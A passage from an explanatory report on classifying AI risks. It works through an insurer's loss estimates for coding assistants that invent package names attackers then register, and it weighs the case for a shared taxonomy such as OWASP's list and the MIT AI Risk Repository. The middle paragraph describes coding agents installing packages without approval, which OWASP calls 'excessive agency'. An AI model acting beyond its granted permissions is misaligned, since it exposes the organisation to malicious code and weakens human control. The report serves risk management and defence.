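| Both | Both changes | €1,000 | €9,000 |

The separate savings add up to €13,000, more than the whole loss. Once the insurer limits new packages, retrieval prevents only another €1,000 in malware losses. But if each invented name wastes ten minutes, retrieval also saves programmers about 33 hours a year by halving the number of invented names from 400 to 200. That saving belongs under misinformation alone because it would exist even without attackers.

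The formula also shows when a third label becomes useful. OWASP warns that many programmers let coding agents install packages without approval. If the insurer's programmers did this, the share installed could rise from 50% to 100% and the expected loss to €20,000. It would then make sense to add the label "excessive agency", because it leads to the further control of running the agent in an isolated environment, where a malicious package can do less damage.

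The insurer can keep several labels for an event without inflating its totals if it gives each event one number and calculates losses by event instead of by label. More labels take more work and give annotators more chances to disagree. For a failure like A, which has one main cause, an extra label may add little. Several labels are worth the effort when each leads to a different control or team.

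### The case for a shared taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues argue that competing lists cause confusion because people use one name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. "Robustness" is also used for different risks. An invented refund rule can count as hallucination, confabulation, misinformation or model failure. If ten insurers each used a different list, a regulator could not add up their incidents.

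Relying on one existing framework also leaves gaps. On average, the frameworks in the repository cover eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covers 20. Only 7% include risks from interactions between AI systems. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), published in December, reports 65 frameworks in the repository, and the number had grown to 74 by the following March.

Even a shared taxonomy would need a criterion to sort by, and engineers, fraud investigators and risk managers ask different questions about the same failure. Slattery and colleagues wanted to create a common reference but produced two taxonomies, one for causes and one for hazards and harms. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project in which researchers used even more, sorting over 1,000 governance documents by risk, industry, stage of the AI life cycle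 and several other criteria.

The repository is also far from being a standard that everyone could apply in the same way. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent users would classify new risks consistently, and the database does not record how likely or severe a risk is. The numbering also differs between the March paper, where subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, and the project's website, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where the two are swapped.

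The argument for a shared taxonomy is strongest for definitions and incident records, because organisations can pool their data only if they describe events in the same way. It is weaker for the classes that guide decisions, since a single list for every reader would probably be too coarse for most of them. Separate lists, however, need crosswalks between them, and these go out of date. OWASP's 2026 edition makes the crosswalks easier to maintain. According to Invicti, it replaced the separate links under each risk with a single appendix that states which version of each framework it uses.

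For the package case, the insurer could record one event with the package's name and the dates when the assistant suggested it, somebody registered it and a programmer installed it. The event would have two labels, misinformation and supply chain, both marked "OWASP 2026". The team that chose the assistant and the team that controls installations would then find the same event, and the dates would show whether the package existed when the assistant first suggested it.
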